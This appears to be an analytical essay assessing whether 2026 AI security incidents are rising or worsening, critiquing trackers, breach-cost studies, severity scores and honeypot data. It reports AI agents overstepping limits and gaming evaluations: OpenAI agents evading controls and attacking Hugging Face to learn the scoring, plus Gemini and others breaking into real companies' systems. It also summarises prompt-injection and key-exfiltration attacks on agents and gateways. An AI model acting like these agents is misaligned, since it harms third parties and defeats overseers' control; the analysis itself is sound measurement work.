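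An attack can be counted only if it also leaves a record that survives. One of the tracker's September entries describes a flaw through which a planted prompt could copy someone's Gmail data and chats into an attacker's ChatGPT account. The victim would have seen only a small activity label. If anyone used the flaw, most victims would have had no evidence to show an investigator. Companies log more of what their agents do, but the agents also do much more, so it is hard to say whether the share of attacks that leave a lasting record has risen or fallen.

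The fourth filter is disclosure. During a security exercise in May, Google's Gemini guessed passwords and got into the systems of three real companies. Google made this public only after journalists asked, according to PointGuard AI. Disclosure of such cases has probably become more likely, because journalists who have heard about one laboratory's runaway agents now know to ask the others, and new reporting duties add some pressure. There is less reason to think disclosure has become more likely when an ordinary company's support assistant leaks a customer's address.

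The number of incidents a list records depends partly on who is looking for them. The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions when Mengesha and colleagues wrote, and 123 named contributors had sent 4,932 of them, an average of 40 each. A few active volunteers can therefore change its totals by starting or stopping. The OECD's monitor relies on a news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. There are now more lists, so an event is more likely to appear on at least one, but the share of events that any single list records can rise or fall.

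Finally, the event must fall within the list's scope. In March a group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in Trivy, a scanner that all kinds of programmers use to find security flaws. PointGuard AI counts the attack as an AI security incident, but an editor with a narrower definition could reasonably leave it out. Scope has probably widened in 2026, if only because editors now have to decide whether to count events involving laboratories' own agents, which rarely came up before.

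These directions are judgements. Nobody has measured the pass rates, so the 1.25 in the table's first row could easily be too low or too high.

### New definitions and new lists

A change of definition can create a trend. Mengesha and colleagues note that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center first devoted a section of its report to AI in the edition covering 2025. The center found that about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud mentioned AI. A chart that treated the missing figure for the previous year as zero would show a sudden jump in AI fraud, although people had complained about it before.

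A count can also rise or fall because the organisations supplying the data change. Verizon compiles a yearly report on data breaches from cases that investigators, insurers and police forces contribute. Between its 2025 and 2026 editions, confirmed breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50, while breaches in the financial sector as a whole rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall reflects noise and the changing mix of contributors. The size of the organisation was also unknown in most of the sector's breaches (648 in the first edition and 892 in the second), so a modest change in how often contributors recorded size could have produced the fall or reversed it.

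New lists have a further problem because someone has to fill in the months before they existed. PointGuard AI (2026) announced its tracker on 19 February. Of the 100 entries on the tracker's page in October, 18 are dated before the announcement, including 17 of the 20 for February. The company must have collected these privately or added them afterwards. Recent stories are easier to find than older ones, so a list filled in afterwards will tend to show incidents rising towards its launch even if attacks were constant. This bias could affect the company's comparison of January with the preceding months.

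The entry numbers allow a rough check on January's count. PointGuard AI's *Mercor AI Supply Chain Breach Erodes Customer Trusts* (2026) is numbered 64 for the year, but it is only the 47th-oldest entry on the tracker's page. If the company numbers entries in order, about 17 older ones have dropped off the page. If those all date from January, that month would have had about 18 entries, close to the 20 in February and 17 in March. This estimate does not cover the months before January.

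### One chain of thefts, four entries

Four of PointGuard AI's entries, including those on the LiteLLM package and the Mercor breach, describe one chain of events. The entry of 1 April is vaguely worded, but PointGuard AI's *Delve Compliance Failure Enables Malware Supply Chain Exposure* shows that it is about LiteLLM, and adds that LiteLLM had been certified by Delve, a start-up that certifies companies' security practices. The entry of 25 March, PointGuard AI's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Attack* (2026), covers an earlier stage, when TeamPCP poisoned Trivy and other developers' tools and so was able to steal passwords and keys. PointGuard AI's page on Mercor attributes the LiteLLM compromise to TeamPCP too, and counts Mercor among thousands of affected companies. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, also traces the Mercor breach to LiteLLM,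 and Mercor confirmed that it was breached.

A fifth entry, on 22 April, is harder to classify. A small group got into Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners. PointGuard AI's *A Contractor’s Keys Unlocked Anthropic’s Restricted Mythos AI Preview* (2026) reports that they used a contractor's login and worked out the web address with the help of data from the Mercor breach. Fortune (2026) also reports the Mercor link. The group reportedly used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and neither account connects them to TeamPCP. It seems right to count this as a separate intrusion, even though it probably wouldn't have happened in the same way without the Mercor breach.

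The March and April entries include six hostile attacks, but four of them belong to the same campaign. Counting by campaign therefore gives a total of three: TeamPCP, Mythos and Vercel. The four linked entries can't be counted as independent attacks, though listing them separately still makes sense for the tracker's readers, because a Mercor customer needs different advice from a programmer who installed LiteLLM.

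Other lists divide the same events differently. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) puts LiteLLM and Mercor into a single entry. Trend Micro, a security company, counts at least seven waves in the TeamPCP campaign, with two more attacks on developers' tools in late April.

The OECD's monitor also produces duplicates, because it groups news articles within a four-day window. If a newspaper returns to a story a week later, the software may open a new entry. Mengesha and colleagues ran their search for self-harm conversations on this monitor too. A model found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles that described a general pattern, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The raw entries grew almost tenfold and the cases threefold, but with so few cases, even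 the threefold growth is weak evidence of a rise.

### Late arrivals

PointGuard AI lists each event under the date someone reported it, so the Gemini intrusions of May appear under 19 September. An entry of 24 September is about an OpenAI agent that got past the access controls of an Australian government site for Medicare statistics. Notification took 84 days, so the intrusion happened by 2 July at the latest, and probably in June. September's 13 entries therefore include at least two events from the spring or early summer.

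Delays of this length seem to be common. Kiteworks' *Supply Chain Breaches* cites a Black Kite report on 136 supplier breaches in 2025, in which the median time to public disclosure was 73 days. Both companies sell security products, and the figure covers suppliers of every kind, so it is only a rough guide to AI incidents.

The effect depends on whether a list is arranged by date of attack or date of report. Suppose that 100 breaches happen every month and that half become public within 73 days. At the end of September, a list arranged by date of attack would contain about half of July's breaches and far fewer of September's, so constant attacks would look like a steep decline. To account for this, Mengesha and colleagues' software waits three months after a period ends before counting it. A list arranged by date of report, such as PointGuard AI's, doesn't have this false decline. But when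 several companies disclose breaches in the same month, it appears to show a surge of attacks in that month, regardless of when the attacks took place.

### Surveys that turn into incidents

Some entries in the OECD's monitor are reports about incidents in general. *AI Drives Majority of Global Security Breaches in 2026*, for example, is about a survey by Gigamon, which sells network monitoring tools. According to the entry, the survey found that AI was involved in 83% of reported breaches. The monitor's software classified the entry as an AI incident because the source article describes harm that AI helped cause. But the survey itself harmed nobody, and the breaches it covers could also have their own entries.

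The OECD's monitor also counted a survey by the security company Bitdefender as an incident, in *AI-Driven Cyberattacks and Data Breaches Highlight Security Gaps*. It counted a product launch as an incident in *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Overwhelm Enterprises, Prompting Launch of Rex Incident Response Platform* (2026), because the article about the product says that large-scale attacks are under way. The monitor also has an entry for the launch of a start-up, *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), although the entry's summary says that "No actual incidents have been reported yet".

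This can create a feedback loop. A security company surveys its market and announces that attacks are rising. News sites cover the announcement, and the monitor's software adds an incident to the monthly total. Trade publications then cite the total as evidence that incidents are rising, as ComplexDiscovery and Help Net Security have done, and the next company can quote them in its own announcement.

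A handful of entries isn't enough to tell how much of the monitor's growth comes from this loop. The monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues wrote. Their check on chatbots suggests that general articles and duplicates can make up most of the entries on a topic, but chatbots are only one topic and attracted an unusual amount of commentary. Measuring the effect for security incidents would require reading a random sample of entries from each year.

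### What keeps attacks off the lists

Other factors lower counts, and their effect may be stronger. The most obvious is secrecy, because a company with no legal duty to disclose an incident has little to gain from telling its customers that someone tricked its assistant. According to Kiteworks, Black Kite's report has 719 named victims and about 26,000 unnamed affected organisations, so the public could identify fewer than 3% of those affected.

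AI's part in an attack can also leave no trace. One of PointGuard AI's September entries concerns malicious software that collects the login tokens of AI coding agents from programmers' computers. A thief can replay such a token to get past a second login check. The company the thief enters next may see what looks like an ordinary employee login. If it discovers the theft at all, it will probably report stolen credentials without mentioning the coding agent they came from.

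News interest in a type of incident also fades. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's material into 14 themes and finds that the share of coverage grew for some, rose and fell for others, and declined for the rest. A declining share need not mean that the harm became rarer. Mengesha and colleagues list novelty and drama among the features that make an event more likely to enter a database, and a technique loses both when it becomes routine. News outlets may not report the fiftieth company whose chatbot gives away customer data, even though the first made headlines. A count that depends on news could therefore level off just as a type of attack becomes common.

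So a flat count would be no more reassuring than a rising one is alarming.

### What happened with zero-days

Security researchers have faced this problem before. Project Zero, a team at Google, keeps a list of zero-days, flaws that attackers are known to have exploited before the maker released a fix. The list had 25 for 2020 and 58 for 2021, about twice the previous record of 28, from 2015. In *The More You Know, The More You Know You Don't Know* (2022), Maddie Stone of Project Zero attributed the jump to better detection and disclosure, rather than simply to greater use of zero-days. Apple and the Android team at Google, for instance, had recently begun to say in their security notices when attackers had already exploited a flaw.

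This was also a judgement, since Stone couldn't see the zero-days that nobody caught. But it came from the people who kept the list, even though reporting a record number of attacks would have given them a more dramatic story. Their count was also more consistent than AI incident counts, because each item was one flaw in one product, with evidence that someone had used it. If that count could double mostly because people were looking harder, so could lists that mix flaws, surveys, accidents and attacks.

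### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose a method for getting past raw counts. An analyst begins with a narrow question of the form "among these people or systems, exposed in this way, how many suffer this harm per year?" The analyst then estimates the total harm and the total exposure for two periods, using whatever sources exist, and works out whether harm per unit of exposure went up or down. The result falls into one of four categories:

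| | Exposure falling | Exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per unit of exposure rising | Concentrating | Escalating |
| Harm per unit of exposure falling | Receding | Mitigating |

If the evidence can't establish either direction, the answer is "unclassifiable". The analyst also gives each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of 2 means there is a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. A computer then draws thousands of possible values and reports how often each category comes up. For self-driving cars, the answer is "mitigating", with a weight of 91%.

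For chatbots and self-harm, the verdict is also "mitigating", but with only 59%. The paper estimates that harmful conversations in the US rose from 2.4 million to 4 million a year, while the conversations in which they could have occurred rose from 4 million to 12 million. Both estimates use the same user numbers, which cancel when one is divided by the other, leaving the share of bad responses. That share comes from OpenAI's published tests of its own models, so the verdict's reliability depends on those tests.

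We can do the same calculation for the AI Index totals if we again pretend that they count attacks. It uses growth factors of 1.55 for harm and 2.6 for exposure, with the paper's uncertainty factors for chatbots (2 for each harm estimate and 1.5 for each exposure estimate). The best guess is that attacks per unit of exposure fell by about 40%, but the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 80% to a rise of about 85%, and there is roughly an 18% chance that the rate rose. The calculation also makes the favourable assumption that ChatGPT's users are the right measure of exposure.

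The method mostly fails to give an answer for real attackers. The paper's closest case to AI security is the question of how many large financial organisations suffer breaches from attacks carried out with AI. Answering it requires the number of attacks on those organisations, including failed and unnoticed ones, which no public source has. The paper calls the question unclassifiable, which seems right. The choice of denominator also matters, because breaches per attack measure how well defences hold, while breaches per system also depend on how often attackers try.

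### Do steady biases cancel?

Someone who trusts the counts could reply that an incomplete list can still show a trend. If a database has always recorded 5% of attacks, its total will double when attacks double. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this argument themselves, but they add that the method of measurement must stay fixed.

The ratio of two years' incident counts equals the ratio of the true numbers of incidents multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities that an incident was recorded. The counts therefore show the true change only if the probability of recording stayed the same. For that, the definition of an incident, the sources and the search effort must not change, and late reports must have had equally long to arrive for both years. The number of duplicate records per incident must also be stable.

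A count can also rise because the mix of attacks changes, if some types are more likely to be recorded than others. Suppose a database records 1% of quiet attacks, such as the theft of a login token, and 50% of loud ones, such as a ransom demand. In the first year, 900 quiet attacks and 100 loud ones produce 59 entries. In the second, 800 quiet attacks and 200 loud ones produce 108. The count has risen by 83%, although the number of attacks is still 1,000 and neither recording probability has changed.

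A shift from probing to exploitation for money could raise the count without any increase in attacks, because exploitation for money tends to be easier to notice. But a reader who saw only the total couldn't distinguish that shift from better detection or more targets.

The conditions might roughly hold for one list with a fixed method over a few months. They are much less plausible for 2024 to 2026, when new trackers opened and laboratories began to disclose what their agents had done. The only direct check among these cases also goes against the assumption that the bias is steady. In the chatbot search, the OECD's monitor had 8 entries for each individual case in 2024 and about 26 in 2025. Those figures rest on four cases in total, so they can't establish how quickly the bias is changing.

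## Are the incidents becoming more severe?

PointGuard AI's January review said that failures were becoming more damaging as well as more frequent. Whether that is right depends on how one measures severity. One can measure potential severity, which is the harm a flaw could do if somebody exploited it, or realised harm, which is what victims lost. People also judge severity by the worst event so far, because it is the most memorable.

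Different measures of severity can move in different directions. The missing-login flaw in Azure AI Foundry had the highest possible CVSS score, but PointGuard AI mentions no victim in its entry. By contrast, attackers took over Instagram accounts just by asking Meta's chatbot to link the accounts to the attackers' email addresses, which it did without checking who owned the accounts. One very large breach can also set a record in a year when most victims lost less than the year before.

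### What an AISSI score measures

According to PointGuard AI's *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, each score is a weighted sum of five ratings between 0 and 10:

AISSI = 0.25 × criticality + 0.20 × propagation + 0.15 × exploitability + 0.15 × supply chain + 0.25 × business impact

Criticality is the importance of the affected systems and data, and propagation is how easily the problem spreads. Exploitability ranges from a theoretical weakness to active attacks. The supply chain rating covers dependence on outside suppliers and open-source code. Business impact is the "realized" harm at the time of the report. The company says the index gives more weight to observed evidence than to hypothetical worst cases.

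An entry with no realised harm should therefore get 0 for business impact, which caps its total at 7.5. Reaching 7.5 would require a 10 on everything else, including exploitability, where a laboratory demonstration should score lower. A more realistic 5.5 for exploitability lowers the cap to about 6.8.

Yet the tracker gives AutoJack a 7.8, though it describes it as research and not an active attack. In June 2026, Microsoft researchers showed that a malicious web page could get an AI browsing agent to start programs on its user's computer. The vulnerable code was part of a research setup, not the standard package Microsoft distributes. PointGuard AI's *AutoJack Turns AI Browsers into Enterprise Attack Paths* rates the business impact at 8 because a successful attack could compromise company computers, "although no confirmed customer impact has been reported".

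PointGuard AI rated two more demonstrations against AI browsers similarly. *BioShocking Tricks AI Browsers Into Handing Over User Passwords* gives a 7 for business impact and *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* gives a 6, with no verified loss in either case. For comparison, the last row of the table shows the ratings for a real break-in, at Hugging Face in July, from PointGuard AI's *OpenAI's Own AI Agent Swarm Autonomously Hacks Hugging Face Infrastructure*.

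| Entry | Criticality | Propagation | Exploitability | Supply chain | Business impact | Total | Total with business impact at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoJack | 8.5 | 8 | 5.5 | 8 | 8 | 7.75 | 5.75 |
| BioShocking | 8 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7.5 | 5.75 |
| PleaseFix | 9 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 7.3 | 5.8 |
| Hugging Face | 8 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 | 8.45 | 6.2 |

AutoJack's total would have been 5.75 if the company had followed its own definition. Instead, AutoJack, a demonstration that harmed nobody, is rated only one point lower for business impact than a breach that Hugging Face reported to law enforcement. The exploitability rating doesn't separate them much either. Its weight is only 15%, so going from a 5 for a proof of concept to an 8 for a confirmed attack adds 0.45 to the total.

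If PointGuard AI counts bad publicity as harm, that might justify a low rating for BioShocking, which brought the makers of AI browsers plenty of it. It would hardly justify an 8 for AutoJack, a weakness that Microsoft found in its own research code. Since April, two other entries whose summaries mention no attack have scored above 7.5: sandbox flaws in the coding tool Cursor (8.2) and flaws in the agent framework CrewAI (7.8). Either somebody suffered harm that the summaries leave out, or these scores also include harm that hasn't happened.

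### Monthly averages

The scores still carry some information. From April to September, the tracker's nine hostile attacks average 7.9, while the other 53 entries average 6.8. The averages for whole months are as follows:

| | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean AISSI, 2026 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 6.5 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 6.4 |

Severity scores fell from February to September but rose from February to July, so the apparent trend depends on which months are compared. The drop from February to September is 0.54 points, about twice its standard error (0.26). If the scores were independent random draws, a difference that large would occur by chance in about one in twenty comparisons. But eight months offer 28 possible pairs, so it would be surprising if no pair differed by that much.

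The averages also depend on the mix of entries. April's four hostile attacks average 8.5 and raise the month's average from 6.7 to 7.1, while September has only one such attack. Excluding hostile attacks from both months reduces the April-to-September decline from 0.7 points to 0.3.

January is harder to compare because PointGuard AI's review listed only examples that scored 7.0 or more. Those seven examples average 7.77, well above February's 6.96, but February's average includes entries that scored below 7.0. The nine February entries that scored 7.0 or more average 7.78, so the serious incidents in the two months were about equally severe on the company's scale. However, the company's claim was about January and the months before it, and the tracker's page has no scores from those earlier months.

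Even a clear trend in these averages would mostly reflect how PointGuard AI's staff rate what they choose to write up. It would be weak evidence about total harm, because the average gives a flaw that affected nobody the same weight as a breach that affected thousands of people.

### Are newly published flaws more dangerous?

CVSS scores measure only potential severity. *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a Trend Micro report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, found that the number of AI-related flaws with a high or critical score rose from 484 in 2024 to 641 in 2025. The report describes severe vulnerabilities as "accelerating" and attributes the longer rise since 2020 partly to more dangerous flaws.

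But the total number of AI-related flaws grew at nearly the same rate. High and critical flaws made up 30.6% of AI-related flaws in 2024 and 30.1% in 2025. The number of critical flaws, the most severe category, fell from 141 to 124. So the number of severe flaws rose, but the average flaw doesn't seem to have become more severe.

The evidence is limited because only 53.5% of the flaws that Girnus and colleagues collected for 2018 to 2025 have a severity score. If scoring fell behind in 2025, the true share of severe flaws could have risen while the recorded share stayed flat.

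### What breaches cost the victims

The best-known figures for realised harm come from IBM's yearly study of data breach costs. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports average losses of $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs private training data from a model's answers, and $5.89 million for prompt injection. The average across all breaches in the study was $4.99 million.

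The study covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. IBM (2026) sponsored and analysed it, and the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried it out. IBM also sells the identity, encryption and automation products that the findings favour, as Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) points out.

The two averages are based on far fewer than 602 cases. About 21% of the organisations, or roughly 126, reported a breach of an AI model or application. The two most common types of AI incident were cloud misconfigurations and compromised applications, interfaces or plug-ins, at 27% each. Inversion and prompt injection can't have been more common than that, so each average covers at most about 34 cases and could easily cover fewer. Prompt injection made up 17% of AI incidents in the 2025 edition, and the same share in 2026 would be about 21 cases.

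Averages of so few breaches are unstable. Suppose that costs differ between organisations with a standard deviation of $6 million, about as large as the average cost. For 34 randomly chosen cases, the standard error of the average is 6/√34, or about $1 million. The gap between model inversion and the average breach is $1.08 million, so chance could explain it. The gap between inversion and prompt injection is only $0.18 million, which is too small to be evidence of a real difference. Replacing one average breach with a $40 million breach would raise the average of 34 cases by about $1 million.

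The real uncertainty is probably larger because the organisations are not a random sample. Emerging Europe reports that the researchers consider their sample biased towards organisations with more mature security programmes, that they extrapolated costs instead of taking them from financial records, and that they didn't test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that did.

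These losses cannot be compared by type with the previous year's. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) gives a single average of $4.46 million for all breaches that targeted an organisation's AI, with no separate averages for inversion or prompt injection. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* puts the 2025 study's sample at 600 organisations, 13% of which had AI-related breaches. That is about 78 cases, of which perhaps 19 were inversion and 13 prompt injection.

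Joos (2026), in *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic*, reports a combined 2026 average of $5.33 million for incidents involving AI, and an average of $4.70 million for the rest. The first figure looks like a 20% rise in a year from $4.46 million, but the two probably cover different kinds of incident. If 21% of breaches cost $5.33 million on average and the other 79% cost $4.70 million, the overall average would be $4.83 million, not $4.99 million. Incidents involving AI would have to make up about 46% of the sample to produce the higher average. The category may therefore include shadow AI (tools that staff use without permission), which featured in 43% of cases.

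Breaches involving shadow AI cost an average of $4.63 million in the 2025 study and $5.39 million in the 2026 study, a rise of 16%. The average for all breaches rose by 12%, so most of the increase isn't specific to AI. Ponemon also draws a new sample of organisations for each edition.

The study's cost figure also includes much more than what attackers take. IBM says lost business and the work of detecting and escalating the breach made up 63% of costs. If a company hires more investigators after a breach, the breach's measured severity goes up even though the attacker did nothing different.

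The change in the share of AI-related breaches is more striking than the change in cost. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that these breaches rose from 13% to 21% of the sample. Two random samples of 600 would almost never differ this much by chance. However, cloud misconfigurations affecting AI workloads tied for first place among incident types in 2026 but aren't among the five types in the 2025 report. Some organisations may therefore have answered yes in 2026 for a kind of incident they wouldn't have counted as an AI incident a year earlier. The larger share is also evidence of how common these breaches are, not of how much harm each one does.

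None of this can show a change in January 2026. Ten of the twelve months in the 2026 study fall in 2025, and the published averages cover the whole period.

### Why records keep falling

New records occur even when severity is not rising, so the single record-breaking incident often cited to show a rise is weak evidence of one. If every year is alike, each of n years is equally likely to contain the worst incident, so the latest year holds the record with probability 1/n. In the fifth year of a list, that is 20%. Monthly lists produce records faster. If a company starts a tracker in January and all twelve months are alike, it should expect about 2.1 new records between February and December (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/12).

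Growth in the number of incidents makes it even more likely that the worst incident is a recent one. If severity doesn't change, every incident is equally likely to be the worst, so the chance that the worst one falls in a given year is that year's share of all incidents. The AI Index totals include 744 incidents from 2023 to 2025, 362 of them in 2025. The chance that the worst incident of the three years happened in 2025 is therefore 49%, compared with 33% if each year had the same number of incidents.

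How far the new record exceeds the old one depends on the distribution. The tallest adult in a group of 200 is usually only a centimetre or two taller than the tallest in a group of 100. Losses from breaches are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few are vastly larger than the rest, so a new record can exceed the old one by much more.

As an example, suppose that every incident costs at least $10,000 and that the chance of a loss above x dollars is 10,000/x. Half of all incidents then cost more than $20,000, one in a hundred costs more than $1 million and one in a thousand more than $10 million. The chance that all of N incidents stay below x is (1 − 10,000/x)^N. Setting this to one half gives the typical size of the worst incident:

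| Incidents in the period | Median loss | Typical worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $20,000 | $1.4 million |
| 200 | $20,000 | $2.9 million |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $14 million |

The worst loss grows in proportion to the number of incidents, although no individual incident has become more dangerous. For insurers of AI systems, this growth is real and expensive, but it is evidence of more incidents, not of greater severity.

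A run of record-breaking cases is weak evidence of a trend. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), by Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, analysed a decade of data breaches in which the headlines suggested steady growth. It found that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased, and that a heavy-tailed distribution could account for the increases that had caught people's attention. This doesn't prove that AI incidents are stable too, since the technology and the number of targets are changing much faster.

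AISSI has the opposite problem, because its scale ends at 10. Business impact can add at most 2.5 points, so a $1 billion loss can't score much higher than a $10 million loss, and the index would barely rise if the worst losses grew much larger. The tracker's highest AISSI score up to September is 9.1, for the theft of customers' credentials from Vercel, which the company listed in April. No entry in the next five months scored higher. If all eight months from February to September were alike, there would be a 3/8 chance of the highest score falling in the first three, so this isn't evidence of a decline either.

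### The laboratories' own agents

The largest case of 2026 by number of participants began in a security evaluation, not with a criminal. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents evaded their controls during the July evaluation, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to PointGuard AI. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events and revoked the affected keys.

The actual harm was smaller than one would expect from these numbers, since nobody has confirmed a loss of customer data. But the agents could have done much more harm, because their credentials allowed them to change files on the platform, from which many organisations download models and datasets. They could in principle have altered material that thousands of others trust.

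The reported damage was also limited in the other five cases in the tracker. Agents linked to OpenAI uploaded thousands of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public library of Ruby code, which had to suspend new registrations while it removed them. Anthropic's models read and changed data in other organisations' live systems. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian Medicare site retrieved unpublished statistics but no patient records. Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in another company's service. PointGuard AI links Meta's case and other incidents to the same configuration mistake by a testing vendor, so the six cases aren't fully independent.

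The agents' apparent aims were also unlike a criminal's. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scoring worked, and less at stealing the answers. A log of the attack would still contain several markers of systematic exploitation, including repeated infrastructure and action after entry, with only monetisation missing.

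How much these cases matter to the totals depends on the measure:

| Tracker entries, July to September 2026 | With laboratories' agents | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 27 | 21 |
| Mean AISSI | 6.88 | 6.83 |
| Highest AISSI | 8.5 | 8.2 |
| Entries other than flaws and research | 8 | 2 |
| Hostile attacks | 1 | 1 |

Excluding the entries about the laboratories' agents hardly changes the average score, because it mostly reflects demonstrations and flaws. But it reduces the number of entries that describe an actual attack, accident or intrusion from eight to two. The previous quarter had nine, eight of them hostile attacks. Such events look about as common as in the spring when the agents' entries are included, but seem to have nearly disappeared when they are excluded, probably because the company wrote up fewer such events.

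## What do attackers do to AI services exposed on the internet?

Incident lists depend on someone noticing an attack and reporting it. Honeypots, which are decoys that log every request they receive, avoid this problem. The operator connects what looks like an ordinary AI server to the internet. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use the server, so each contact counts as an attempt, even if many turn out to be harmless.

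But a decoy can only record attempts on the service it imitates. *Descriptor* (2026) presents data from decoys of ordinary services. A decoy for internet telephony recorded mostly attacks on telephony, and another recorded mostly attacks on Telnet, an old protocol for remote login. A decoy also records only the people who find it, and someone who has bought a stolen password for a particular company has no reason to visit one.

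Some AI decoys return prepared answers instead of running a model. An intruder who would have stolen something may lose interest after a few requests, and the attempted theft will then look like probing in the log.

### A burst at New Year

GreyNoise, which sells data on internet scanning, ran decoys that imitated Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own servers. The decoys recorded 91,403 sessions between October 2025 and January 2026. In *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions*, eSecurity Planet interpreted these sessions as a sign that attackers "have moved beyond experimentation", nearly the same claim that PointGuard AI makes.

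Two internet addresses produced 80,469 sessions in eleven days, starting on 28 December. GreyNoise's wording suggests that its total includes these sessions, which would make them 88% of it. The two addresses averaged about 7,300 sessions a day, while all other visitors together probably averaged between 100 and 200. A chart of daily sessions would show a jump at almost exactly the time when PointGuard AI saw attackers change their behaviour, but one person with two rented servers could have caused the jump.

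These visitors mostly sent trivial messages, such as "hi" or a question about the number of US states. The replies show whether a server gives strangers free access to a model, and roughly which model it is. This is probing, but GreyNoise thinks a professional was building a list of targets, because the same addresses had previously tried to exploit more than 200 known flaws. *First Publicly Confirmed Threat Actor Targeting AI Systems*, a newsletter article from January 2026, uses the same history to rule out well-meaning researchers. Although rented addresses can change hands, the history makes criminal intent likely. The sessions are still evidence of preparation, not of "systematic exploitation".

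By contrast, GreyNoise judged that a smaller campaign was probably the work of security researchers or bug-bounty hunters, because the senders confirmed their results through a callback service that testers commonly use. The campaign used server-side request forgery (SSRF), which tricks a server into contacting an address that the attacker chooses. The requests came from 62 addresses in 27 countries and included 1,688 sessions in 48 hours over Christmas. GreyNoise added that the scale and timing suggested the senders were stretching the rules.

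Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, later saw similar requests and was more suspicious. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* describes a few dozen requests from three addresses in March and April 2026. It calls them "a recon campaign, not yet exploitation", but argues that they went beyond ordinary bug hunting because security services had flagged the addresses as malicious. However, one of the three was an exit point of the anonymity network Tor, which relays traffic for many people, so its bad reputation is weak evidence about any one of them. GreyNoise's more tentative judgement seems better supported. Attackers and bug bounty hunters would send the same requests, so the requests alone can't show which group sent them.

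### A market for stolen model access

Pillar Security, another company that sells AI security, ran decoys over the same winter. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) report about 35,000 sessions in 40 days, though their average of 972 a day implies 36 days. They link some of this traffic to silver.inc, a website that sells access to more than 30 model providers without the providers' permission. They say the site charges 40–60% below the normal price, advertises on Discord and Telegram, and accepts cryptocurrency and PayPal.

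If the link to silver.inc is right, the shop is selling access gained through LLMjacking, and the monetisation marker is present. The decoys recorded only testing. Someone using an address that Cohen and Fogel tie to silver.inc tried placeholder passwords, asked which models were available and checked the quality of the answers, typically two to eight hours after a public scanning service had visited. The link rests largely on the fact that silver.inc's servers are in the same block of 256 addresses. The hosting company reportedly tolerates criminal customers, so the address could belong to another customer running a separate business. Buying access from the shop and tracing it to a hijacked server would be much stronger evidence.

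The testing address is also one of GreyNoise's two, and it accounted for 30,514 of GreyNoise's sessions. This makes GreyNoise's suspicion of a criminal purpose more plausible. But because the two studies' data came partly from the same machine, they aren't independent evidence that attackers in general had become more purposeful.

The 35,000 figure also doesn't measure the size of the resale operation, because by late January 60% of the traffic to Pillar's decoys came from a separate group looking for MCP servers. Cohen and Fogel found no confirmed connection between that group and the shop. Automated opportunistic scanners can easily send a thousand requests a day, so the high volume does not rule out opportunistic scanning, although Cohen and Fogel argue that it "confirms systematic targeting."

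### Spring attacks on LiteLLM

Zenity ran decoys that imitated model servers, AI gateways and agents on several cloud providers in different regions. Its *Proof Over Prediction* reports nearly 10,000 attack attempts, about a third of them from two campaigns against the gateway LiteLLM.

The larger campaign was clearly an attempt to steal keys. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* counts 2,721 requests from 21 addresses between 7 April and 1 June 2026. All but 17 appear to have come from a single tool, whose requests were designed to make the gateway test a connection to the attacker's server and send its own master key with it. Each request included labels for the victim and the stolen key, and directed the key to one of two fixed servers. Zenity Labs replayed the request against a real, vulnerable copy of LiteLLM and received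 the key.

This campaign has three markers of exploitation: a tool written for the target's internals, reused infrastructure and an attempt to take credentials. A bounty hunter could have demonstrated the flaw on one server without collecting working keys from every gateway that would return them. The campaign lacks the marker of speed, because the underlying flaw had been public since September 2024 and the attackers used a variant that the original fix had missed.

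Accounts of the other campaign, which used the flaw CVE-2026-40217, disagree about how quickly it began. Zenity says exploitation started within five days of disclosure. Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* says attackers sometimes acted within a day of publication, and lists this flaw under that heading. Expert Insights' *Attackers Exploit Enterprise AI Infrastructure To Launch Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports hundreds of exploitation attempts on the day the patch came out.

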